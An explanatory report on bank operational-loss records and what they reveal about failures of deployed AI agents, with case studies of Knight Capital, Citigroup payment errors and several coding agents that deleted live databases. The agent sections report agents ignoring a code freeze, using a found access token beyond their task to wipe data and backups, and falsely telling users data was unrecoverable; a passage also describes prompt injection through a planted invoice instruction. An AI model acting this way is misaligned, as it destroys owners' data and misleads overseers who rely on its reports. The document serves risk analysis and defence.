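# What banking operational-risk loss records suggest about failures of deployed AI agents

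## How banks record operational losses, and what AI agents do in banks

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money because a process, person or system fails, or because of an outside event such as a theft or flood. Payments to the wrong account and fines for misleading customers are both operational losses. A borrower's default is normally a credit loss, which banks count separately. Banks have used a common classification for operational losses for more than twenty years, and the pooled records now cover well over a million events. Few other sources have as much information about how routine office work goes wrong and what the errors cost.

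Banks have begun to hand some of that work to AI agents. These are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that can use software tools and take several steps towards a goal with little human input. Agents are too new to have a long loss history, so banks' older loss records are a natural place to look for guidance. How useful they are depends partly on what banks record and leave out.

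### The seven event types

Banks use the definition of operational risk in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the international rulebook on bank capital. The definition covers losses from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. It includes legal risk, such as fines, penalties and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If customers leave a bank after an outage, the compensation it pays them is an operational loss, but the income it no longer earns from them is not.

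A companion chapter, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, sets out seven event types:

| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader deliberately misstates the value of a position |
| External fraud | A thief forges a customer's signature |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins damages for discrimination |
| Clients, products and business practices | A bank sells customers an investment that does not suit them |
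| Damage to physical assets | A flood wrecks a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault takes the payment system offline |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk types the wrong amount into a payment |

The fourth type and the last are easy to confuse because an honest mistake can lead to either. A loss belongs under clients, products and business practices if the bank failed in a professional duty to a client, even through simple negligence, or if the product was flawed. It belongs under execution if the bank failed to process something correctly.

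### What a loss record holds

A loss event is one recorded occurrence that cost a bank money. The bank records the gross loss, which is the loss before any recovery. This includes write-downs, settlements, fees for outside lawyers and advisers, repair costs, and money set aside for a probable payout. A recovery is money that later comes back from a third party, such as an insurer, a fraudster or the recipient of a misdirected transfer. The net loss is the gross loss minus recoveries, which the bank may subtract only once the cash has arrived.

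Each record also has three kinds of date. The date of occurrence is when the event happened or began, the date of discovery is when the bank became aware of it, and the date of accounting is when the bank recorded the loss in its profit and loss account. The gap between the first two is the detection lag. The accounting date can be much later than the other two, and one event may have several accounting dates. In an example from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a bank that sets aside €1 million for a legal case in 2018 and settles for €1.2 million in 2019 records €1 million in the first year and the remaining €200,000 in the second.

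Banks' loss data exclude events below a threshold, which is normally €20,000. National supervisors may raise it to €100,000 for larger banks for the calculation of average annual losses. The threshold applies to an event's total loss over a ten-year window, net of recoveries. An event that costs €16,000 one year and €7,000 the next therefore meets the standard threshold, because its total is €23,000.

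If a supplier pays for the damage its software causes a bank, the bank has no operational loss to record. Banks must describe the causes of each event, but only in detail proportionate to its size, so a line or two could be enough for a €25,000 mistake by an AI agent.

The largest gap concerns near misses, which are errors that could have caused a loss but that somebody caught or reversed in time. An error that causes no loss never reaches the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation … supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) also excludes any loss that a bank recovers in full within five working days. If a bank sends €5 million to the wrong company on Monday and has it back by Thursday, it records no loss event, but if only €4.9 million comes back in that time, it records a gross loss of €100,000. A bank may keep its own log of near misses, but the loss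 data set does not include them.

This limits any comparison with AI agents. Researchers who test an agent can count every wrong action it takes, whereas a loss database holds only the errors that got past each check, that nobody reversed quickly and that cost more than the threshold. An agent's error rate in a test will therefore usually look worse than a bank's frequency of loss events, even where the underlying work is equally good.

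### The shape of the data

The most complete data on American losses come from confidential reports that large banks file with the Federal Reserve. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) covers 259,408 of these loss events, each of at least $20,000, at 36 US bank holding companies between 2010 and 2018. Losses involving clients, products and business practices came to about $128.7 billion, or 70.2% of the total. Execution and process errors came to $32.2 billion, or about 17.6%. The paper prints 18.6% for that share, but 17.6% matches its dollar figures and makes the shares add up to 100%. The other five event types accounted for $22.4 billion.

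These proportions are specific to the period the sample covers. The sample starts soon after the 2008 financial crisis, when US banks were paying very large settlements over mortgages, and many of its most severe events fall under clients, products and business practices. It ends before banks could have used agents built on large language models. McLemore and Mihov found higher losses at banks that employed more AI specialists, but those specialists worked on earlier kinds of AI.

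The same paper shows how little of this becomes public. One earlier study that used commercial databases of publicly reported losses had about 7,300 events, and another had 2,426. Those databases also omit substantial losses that appear in the supervisory data. The famous cases are well documented, often by regulators with access to internal files, but they are a small selection that partly reflects press attention. Public reports of AI failures very likely have the same bias.

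*Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) gives a more recent and international view. It is published by ORX, the member-owned association through which banks pool their loss data, and draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events. Gross losses from these events were €674 billion, an average of roughly €520,000 per event. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years. Over the same period, individual event types moved in different directions, and the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

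Both findings need caution. Legal cases can take years to reach the accounts, so a low total for a recent year may still rise. For technology failures, severity means the size of each loss, and one or two very expensive outages can triple the average. The increase is consistent with growing dependence on fragile systems, but it does not establish a trend, and the summary does not connect it to AI.

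The most frequent kind of operational loss may not be the one that costs banks the most. In ORX's *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade*, which covers 2023, banks reported 65,411 events with an average loss of €231,651, which implies a total of about €15 billion. Fraud accounted for more than half of the events (36,811), mostly in small amounts, but more than half of the money, almost €8 billion, was lost to failed transactions and accounting errors. In the earlier US data, by contrast, losses from client matters were much larger than those from transaction errors.

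Losses fell again in 2024, to €13.8 billion, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years. ORX suggested that the spread of digital processes may have helped by reducing conduct and transaction problems. ORX did not test this, but automation can remove errors as well as add them. External fraud remained frequent, with 34,445 events in 2024 after a peak of 39,651 in 2022, and detection also took longer in the regions where fraud events increased.

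### Why a few events dominate

Operational losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. McLemore and Mihov found that the average bank in their sample lost $181 million a quarter, with a standard deviation of $645 million. The "London Whale" trading scandal at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 cost more than $6.2 billion, over thirty times that average.

An invented example shows what this does to a loss record. Suppose a bank records 1,000 events in ten years:

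| Number of events | Loss per event | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | €50,000 | €45 million |
| 95 | €500,000 | €47.5 million |
| 4 | €10 million | €40 million |
| 1 | €400 million | €400 million |

The losses total €532.5 million, and one event accounts for three quarters of that. The average loss is €532,500, although nine in ten events cost €50,000 each. Without the largest event, the average would be about €133,000.

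If an event of this size struck such a bank at random, once in twenty years on average, about six banks in ten would go ten years without one. Their records would look four times better than this bank's by luck alone. Over two years, nine in ten would avoid such an event. A bank that has run an AI agent for two years without a serious loss has therefore learned something about the agent's everyday errors, but almost nothing about its tail losses, which are rare and very large.

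Software also affects how small errors add up. When a thousand clerks make occasional mistakes, the mistakes are mostly unrelated and the yearly cost is fairly steady. A single software defect can produce the same error in many transactions at once. An error of €200 is far below any reporting threshold, but the same error on 50,000 accounts costs €10 million. Basel requires banks to have a policy on how they group related losses, and that policy helps determine whether these errors are reported as one large event or mostly go unreported because each is below the threshold.

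### One fault, several categories

The seven event types mostly describe what happened rather than why, which makes losses due to AI hard to count. For example, if an agent sometimes treats text in the documents it reads as instructions, that one defect could cause losses under four event types. If a criminal plants an instruction in an invoice, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent pays the criminal, the loss is external fraud. If the agent misreads a harmless note on a genuine invoice and pays it twice, the loss is an execution error. If it follows a stray line in an email and sends one customer's details to another, the loss falls under clients, products and business practices. If the text sets off an endless loop of requests that brings down a system, the loss is business disruption.

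Basel's list of examples has the same split. It puts "Model errors" under clients, products and business practices, "Model / system misoperation" under execution, and software failures under business disruption.

Zhao, El-Jahel and Margaritis instead sorted more than 5,000 incidents by cause, using records from a large New Zealand bank between 2007 and 2023. Human factors, such as poor training and lapses in procedure, accounted for more than half of the incidents but were associated with less severe outcomes. The study covers only one bank, and it is harder to agree on what caused an incident than on what happened. If a tired employee approves an agent's mistaken payment, for example, the cause could be the employee, the agent or the manager who set the workload.

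In August 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for banks in the EU, published its *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk*. The new taxonomy keeps the seven event types, divides them into 26 categories and adds fifteen attributes, or flags. A bank must put each event in only one category, but it attaches every flag that applies. Four flags identify the line of business. The others cover legal risk (two flags), model risk, technology risk with and without a cyber-attack, credit risk, market risk, third-party risk, environmental and social risk, greenwashing, and business continuity.

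None of the fifteen identifies AI. The only mention of AI is in the description of a category called "model methodology", which covers errors in a model's design or assumptions. There the EBA noted that a fault in an AI component could count as model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The model-risk flag is not a reliable substitute for an AI flag, because the EBA's draft ties it to certain categories. It is compulsory for model methodology and for "model implementation and use", optional for data management, and unavailable elsewhere. If an agent enters a wrong amount and the bank files the event as a processing failure, the bank cannot add the model-risk flag. Another bank might file the same mistake under model implementation and use, and would then have to add the flag.

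The EBA considered recording causes but decided against it, reasoning that the categories and flags already let banks and supervisors identify the main ones. That is true of causes that have a flag, but AI has none. A bank could attach the technology and third-party flags to a loss caused by an AI agent it bought from a supplier, but it could attach the same flags to a loss caused by a supplier's ordinary outage.

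The EBA's flag for cyber losses is a precedent for flagging AI losses. Its earlier draft had separate categories for cyber-attacks, but respondents objected that these losses were hard to separate from other system failures. The EBA replaced the categories with a flag because cyber losses cut across event types. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) welcomed the change, which matched a flag that ORX was adding to its own data. The Basel Committee has also suggested a flag for losses with a climate-related cause. The case for a flag is at least as strong for AI losses, which also cut across event types. According to Risk.net's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*, experts expect the extra flags to let banks track AI losses. For now, a bank that wants a clear count would have to add its own flag, and other banks would not have to use the same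 definition.

The taxonomy is now law in the EU. The Commission adopted the regulation on 28 May 2026, and it entered into force on 23 September, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). Banks must sort losses into the seven event types back to 2016, but they may apply the new categories and flags only from 2025. For some years, therefore, even the indirect signs of AI losses will have only a short history.

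### AI agents and their three settings in banking

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and permissions and takes several steps towards a goal with little human input. Its permissions are the systems it can reach and the actions it can take there without further approval. For example, an agent asked to clear up a payment that matches no invoice might search the ledger, open two likely invoices, compare the names and amounts, and post a correction. After each action, the model reads the result and chooses the next action.

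Banks have used other kinds of automation for decades. A conventional script follows the same steps every time and tends to stop when it meets something unexpected. A credit-scoring model produces a number that a person or another program uses. An agent chooses its own steps and can continue through an unexpected case, which makes it useful but also makes its errors harder to foresee. If it misreads an invoice, the error enters the ledger unless the agent's permissions block the entry or a person catches the mistake. Better models should make such errors rarer, but how much a single error can cost depends largely on the agent's permissions.

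Figures on banks' use of AI agents are harder to find than figures on their use of AI in general. Risk.net's *Operational Risk Benchmarking* (2026) found that 81% of banks use AI tools or techniques in at least one area of operational risk, most often in cyber-related work. AI is therefore already common in banks' control functions. But the survey does not show how many banks let a model act on its own, because it counts all AI, including long-established fraud detectors. It also covers only risk management, not payments or customer service.

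How easily a loss can be traced to an agent depends a good deal on whose agent it is and whom it serves. Some agents do a bank's internal work, such as matching payments, checking documents or writing code. The bank chooses these agents, sets their permissions and can log everything they do. Most of their errors would appear as execution losses or system failures, and the bank's staff have the best chance of finding them, through the same reconciliations that catch human mistakes.

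An agent that serves customers might explain a fee, handle a disputed charge or change an address. The bank still controls the agent, but a wrong answer may breach a duty to a client, and the loss may be compensation or a fine. The loss may also take longer to surface, because a customer who receives a confident but incorrect explanation has little reason to complain until the error affects them.

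Customers may also use their own agents, such as an assistant authorised to pay bills or move savings between accounts. The bank has not tested such an agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer, because it uses valid credentials. If the agent pays the wrong person, the parties could disagree about whether the customer authorised the payment, whether fraud took place and who should bear the cost. If the bank reimburses the customer, it may record a loss event, probably under "external fraud" or "clients, products and business practices". The bank's records will not include the error if the customer or the agent's supplier bears the cost, because the bank has lost nothing.

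## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty software release that nobody could stop for 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012 because one software defect was repeated in millions of trades. Banks run similar trading systems, though Knight was not a bank, and few software failures in finance have such a detailed public account. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

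### What happened on 1 August

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange launched a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

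Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Knight also reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

By then Power Peg was also defective. It had originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

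Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

An internal system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

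When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading on customer orders that were already complete. Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

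By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 parent orders had led to more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

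Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Several firms helped rescue Knight, including its rival Getco, which later merged with it. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Four separate failures

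The release was incomplete because one person missed a server. Human errors like this are common in banks' loss records, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have caught this one.

The missed server was dangerous only because it could still call an old function, Power Peg. The function had done no harm in nine years of disuse, so Knight had little reason to notice it. If Knight had deleted it in 2003, the eighth server would probably have failed to process the new orders properly, a much smaller problem.

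The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened. They were accurate and named the right system, but no one was assigned to read them.

Finally, Knight had no tested means of stopping SMARS. As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

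Knight would probably have avoided the loss entirely if it had installed the new code on every server, removed Power Peg, or had someone read the emails. A quick way to stop SMARS would have made the loss far smaller.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The 2012 loss was about sixty times larger, so the size of the first loss was a poor guide to what a similar weakness could cost.

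### Why the loss depended on the time to stop

The loss from a faulty program grows for as long as it keeps running, unlike the fixed loss from a single mistaken payment. Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute.

The loss probably accelerated. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that pushes a price up by buying pays more for each further share, and loses the difference if the price falls back. If a program buys q shares a minute and each share raises the price by k, then after t minutes it has bought qt shares at an average of kqt/2 above the starting price. If the price then returns to its starting level, the loss is kq²t²/2, so doubling the time quadruples the loss.

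The table applies both patterns to Knight's final loss. The figures are only illustrative, because real prices move less regularly and the failed repair increased the number of faulty servers partway through the incident.

| Orders stopped after | Loss, if proportional to time | Loss, if proportional to time squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $6 million |
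| 15 minutes | $153 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

In either case, stopping SMARS within five minutes would have avoided close to 90% of the loss, or more. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. At that pace, even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders within a minute.

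A standard loss record would not show how long Knight took to stop the faulty software. The dates of occurrence and discovery would both be 1 August 2012, and a detection lag of zero days would suggest that the firm responded well. Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but could not stop it for 45 minutes. A bank that wants to learn from failures of automated systems would need to record separately how many minutes each failure took to stop.

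### AI agents that have damaged live systems

Since 2025, several companies and developers have described AI agents that deleted data or disrupted live systems. The best-known cases come from outside banking, and most involve agents that write software or manage servers.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent had direct access to the live database because the same database was used for development. SaaStr reported that the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. According to the agent, the deletion took seconds. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that he recovered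 it himself.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned no data. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the recovery. The shared database is a better-supported explanation of how the damage was possible. Replit has since changed the design, and its documentation now describes agent sessions that connect to a separate development database.

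In December 2025, Amazon had a 13-hour interruption whose cause is disputed. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", that the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requires authorisation by default.

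These accounts can be reconciled. Broad permissions made the deletion possible, and if the Financial Times is right, the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, a check similar to the one Knight lacked.

In early 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a website. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), his account of the incident, says the agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes whole server setups, and wiped the live platform of his course site. Fortune (2026) traced the error to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The command also removed the recovery snapshots, but Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. According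 to Tom's Hardware, the agent had earlier advised Grigorev against putting both sites on shared infrastructure, the setup that later made its error so damaging.

The most detailed supplier's account concerns PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its coding agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to delete the live database and its backups with one request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their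 data* (2026).

Backups do not always recover the data an agent destroys. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described an agent with unrestricted rights that destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Another agent, with access to a live server, reportedly erased a finished television season, and the backups failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

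Nobody knows how common such events are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counted 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells AI security products. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

### Where the comparison holds

Old functions caused trouble at both Knight and PocketOS. Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's website already delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that users could undo it. The agent used an older route that deleted data immediately. Railway had left this route open, much as Knight had left Power Peg on its servers. Railway has since added the same delay to the older route.

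For an agent, outdated documents can be as dangerous as outdated code. Amazon said that one of a series of outages on its shopping site in March 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an old internal wiki. Tighter permissions for the tool would not have helped, because a person made the change.

Replit's code freeze and Knight's $2 million limit also had the same weakness, in that people had stated the rule but no system enforced it. An instruction in capital letters may make an agent less likely to do something, but removing the agent's access to the live database makes the action impossible by that route.

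AI can also make failures like Knight's more common without an agent touching a live system. When AI finds security flaws, technology teams may release more fixes under more time pressure, which gives them more chances to miss a server. After a run of outages in November 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that teams were hurrying to fix flaws AI had found, and that some of the fixes were causing failures.

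### Where it breaks down

Most of the agent cases differ from Knight's in how the damage built up. SMARS made millions of small errors, so there was time to intervene. The PocketOS agent did its damage in one request, and no person could have stopped it. The harm depended on whether someone could reverse the deletion and how long that took. In such a case, losses grow until the service is restored rather than until the agent stops. A deletion can sometimes be undone completely, but Knight had traded with other firms and had to bear the cost of closing its positions.

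A bank could face either kind of failure. An agent that sends wrong payments all morning resembles SMARS, and the bank needs a fast way to stop it. To protect customer records from an agent that erases them, the bank needs delayed deletion and backups that the agent cannot reach.

Agents are usually slower than trading software because the model has to produce each step, which gives people more time to stop them. But an agent can also write a command that repeats an action very quickly, which removes that extra time. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 450 a second.

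SMARS repeated one fixed action, which should have made its error easy to detect. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. An agent can vary what it does, so a series of harmful actions may not have an obvious pattern. Galletti (2026) argued in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot in real time and that the problems can compound while it keeps working in a bank's systems. This is a good reason not to rely only on rules that detect known errors. A cap on the total value of payments works however the agent varies them, as long as every payment is checked against it.

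An agent may also try to repair its own mistake. Abdelwahab argued that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) had a similar concern. The risk is real, but people don't always stop either. Knight's own staff kept the system running and spread the fault to seven more servers. An agent that can diagnose a fault quickly might do better. Whether a person or an agent is responding, it is safer to cut the connection before attempting a repair.

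False reports are a newer problem. Knight's emails were correct, but nobody read them. Lemkin did read what Replit's agent reported, which was false, and he nearly gave up on recoverable data. The agent in Antipov's case correctly reported that it had destroyed the database, but the person in charge cannot tell a true report from a false one by reading it. A bank therefore needs to confirm the state of its systems from logs and backups that the agent cannot alter.

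An agent should be easier to stop than SMARS in one respect. Staff can end its session and cancel its credentials without knowing why it went wrong. Stopping SMARS would have interrupted genuine customer orders along with the faulty ones, since the program carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. If an agent only matches invoices, the bank can pause it and let people do the work for a day, though that becomes harder once the bank has cut the staff who used to do it. Cancelling the credentials the bank gave an agent also won't be enough if it has picked up others, as the PocketOS agent did.

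### How a bank would classify these events

If Knight had been a bank, it would most naturally have recorded the loss under execution, delivery and process management. SMARS stayed online and processed orders wrongly, which fits Basel's example of "Model / system misoperation". Another bank might choose business disruption and system failures because the software was faulty. The $12 million penalty would probably be recorded as part of the same loss event, with a later accounting date.

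An agent that deletes a database and takes a service offline would usually cause a business disruption loss. If it corrupts records while the service keeps running, and the bank then makes wrong payments, the loss fits better under execution. But several of the cases above might never enter a bank's loss data. Lemkin recovered his records, and Amazon's interruption apparently affected few customers. A bank in the same position could have a serious control failure without losing more than €20,000.

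Even a loss large enough to record might not be recognisable as an AI failure, because the bank could attribute it to misconfigured access, as Amazon did.

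## Citigroup, 2020 to 2024: mistakes that passed human approval

Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, had people and warnings in place to catch mistakes, unlike Knight Capital, where nobody checked the work of the technician who missed a server. Between 2020 and 2024, three errors still got past them: a loan repayment of $894 million that nobody had asked for, a share order more than 7,000 times too large, and an account credit of $81 trillion.

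These cases are relevant to AI agents because an obvious way to make an agent safer is to have a person approve its actions. Courts and regulators have described two of the three incidents in enough detail to show what each person saw on the screen before approving.

### The Revlon payment of August 2020

Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It collected Revlon's payments and passed them to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it intended to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, described what happened in *In re Citibank* (2022).

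Some lenders were swapping their part of the loan for a new one that day. The easiest way to record the swap in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. By default, Flexcube would then wire the principal, the amount borrowed, to the lenders. Staff had to override that default and send the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank.

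The override had three boxes, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, which Judge Park (2022) called "cryptically named" in a separate opinion in *In re Citibank*. Under Citibank's manual, staff were supposed to set all three to the wash account. The employee who entered the payment set only PRINCIPAL.

Citibank required three people to approve such a payment. One employee of a contractor in India entered it, a second checked it, and a Citibank senior manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three wrongly believed that PRINCIPAL was the only box that mattered. "Looks good, please proceed," the manager wrote. "Principal is going to wash."

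The next Flexcube warning was that funds would leave the bank, and the checker had to choose whether to continue without being shown the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning was consistent with a correct payment, and he clicked "yes". If he had seen a total of $901.8 million where he expected $7.8 million, he would very likely have stopped.

About fifteen hours later, at around 9 a.m., the same man began a routine comparison of the previous day's incoming and outgoing payments and quickly saw that far too much money had gone out. He knew no more about Flexcube than he had the evening before, but he was now looking at what the bank had paid rather than the settings on a form. The team still blamed the software at first, and the manager warned colleagues that the wash account did not work.

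### Why about $500 million did not come back

Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten other managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so these lenders had received far more through Citibank's mistake than they could have got by selling.

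Recipients normally have to return mistaken payments. The ten managers relied on an exception called "discharge for value", which can let a creditor keep money paid by mistake if it settles a genuine debt and the creditor neither caused the mistake nor had notice of it. In 2021 the trial court ruled for the managers. The lenders were owed the money, and each had received the exact amount outstanding.

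The Second Circuit overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022. It held that the lenders had no right to repayment when Citibank paid them, because the loan was not due for another three years. It also held that they had seen enough warning signs to count as having notice of the mistake. Nobody had told them of an early repayment, although the loan agreement required such notice, and Citibank's statements mentioned only interest. *What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explained that the court expected each lender to have telephoned Citibank to ask. Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

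In a loss database, the payment would be an execution error that was detected quickly but took a very long time to recover from. The cost depended heavily on who received the money. If every lender had returned it as quickly as the first group did, the error would have been little more than a near miss. A bank whose agent pays the wrong party also depends on the recipient or the courts to get the money back.

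### The $444 billion order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a London trader at Citigroup Global Markets wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. He typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This entered 58 million units of a share index, or $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, reconstructed the next fifteen minutes in its *Final Notice* (2024).

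The trader checked the order by looking at a field that normally multiplied the quantity by the index price, about $7,684, to show the order's total value. The data feed that supplied the price was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number he expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct, much larger value, but he did not look at them.

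A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's arm for supervising large financial firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 were "hard blocks", which the trader could not override. The rest were "soft blocks", which he could dismiss all at once without reading, and he did. The soft warning designed to catch an oversized basket relied on the same missing price data, so instead of the total it displayed "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

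A final confirmation box did show the remaining value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

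Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order, while the warnings that relied on the trader's judgement stopped none of it. The sales that went through still coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad European share index within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

An automatic hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but Citigroup had not installed it in London. It did so eleven days after the incident, with the limit set at $4 billion. That would stop a repeat of this error but still allow an order almost seventy times larger than the one the trader intended. A hard limit caps the damage from very large mistakes, but other checks have to catch smaller ones.

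The monitoring teams did not catch the mistake in time either. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended trades, and that team did not email a colleague until about twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake himself when he opened a separate risk system, expecting a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly.

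In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines were larger than the trading loss. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately, when the error had passed through several. The PRA had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's trading controls in the four years before the incident.

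### The $81 trillion credit of April 2024

The third error cost nothing. It became public only because the Financial Times saw an internal account, which it described in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (The Irish Times, 2025). Four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil had triggered a check for possible sanctions violations. Citigroup cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen.

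The amount field on that screen already contained fifteen zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second person, assigned to check the entry, also missed the mistake. The bank processed the credit at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes later a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and Citigroup reversed the entry within hours.

No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its controls would have stopped it from leaving. That is plausible, since no bank has $81 trillion to send. But an automatic cap on the amount field would have rejected the entry at once, without anyone having to notice the error. According to the internal report, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year and thirteen the year before. Banks leave near misses out of their loss data, so none of these would appear there.

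### Three approvals can amount to one check

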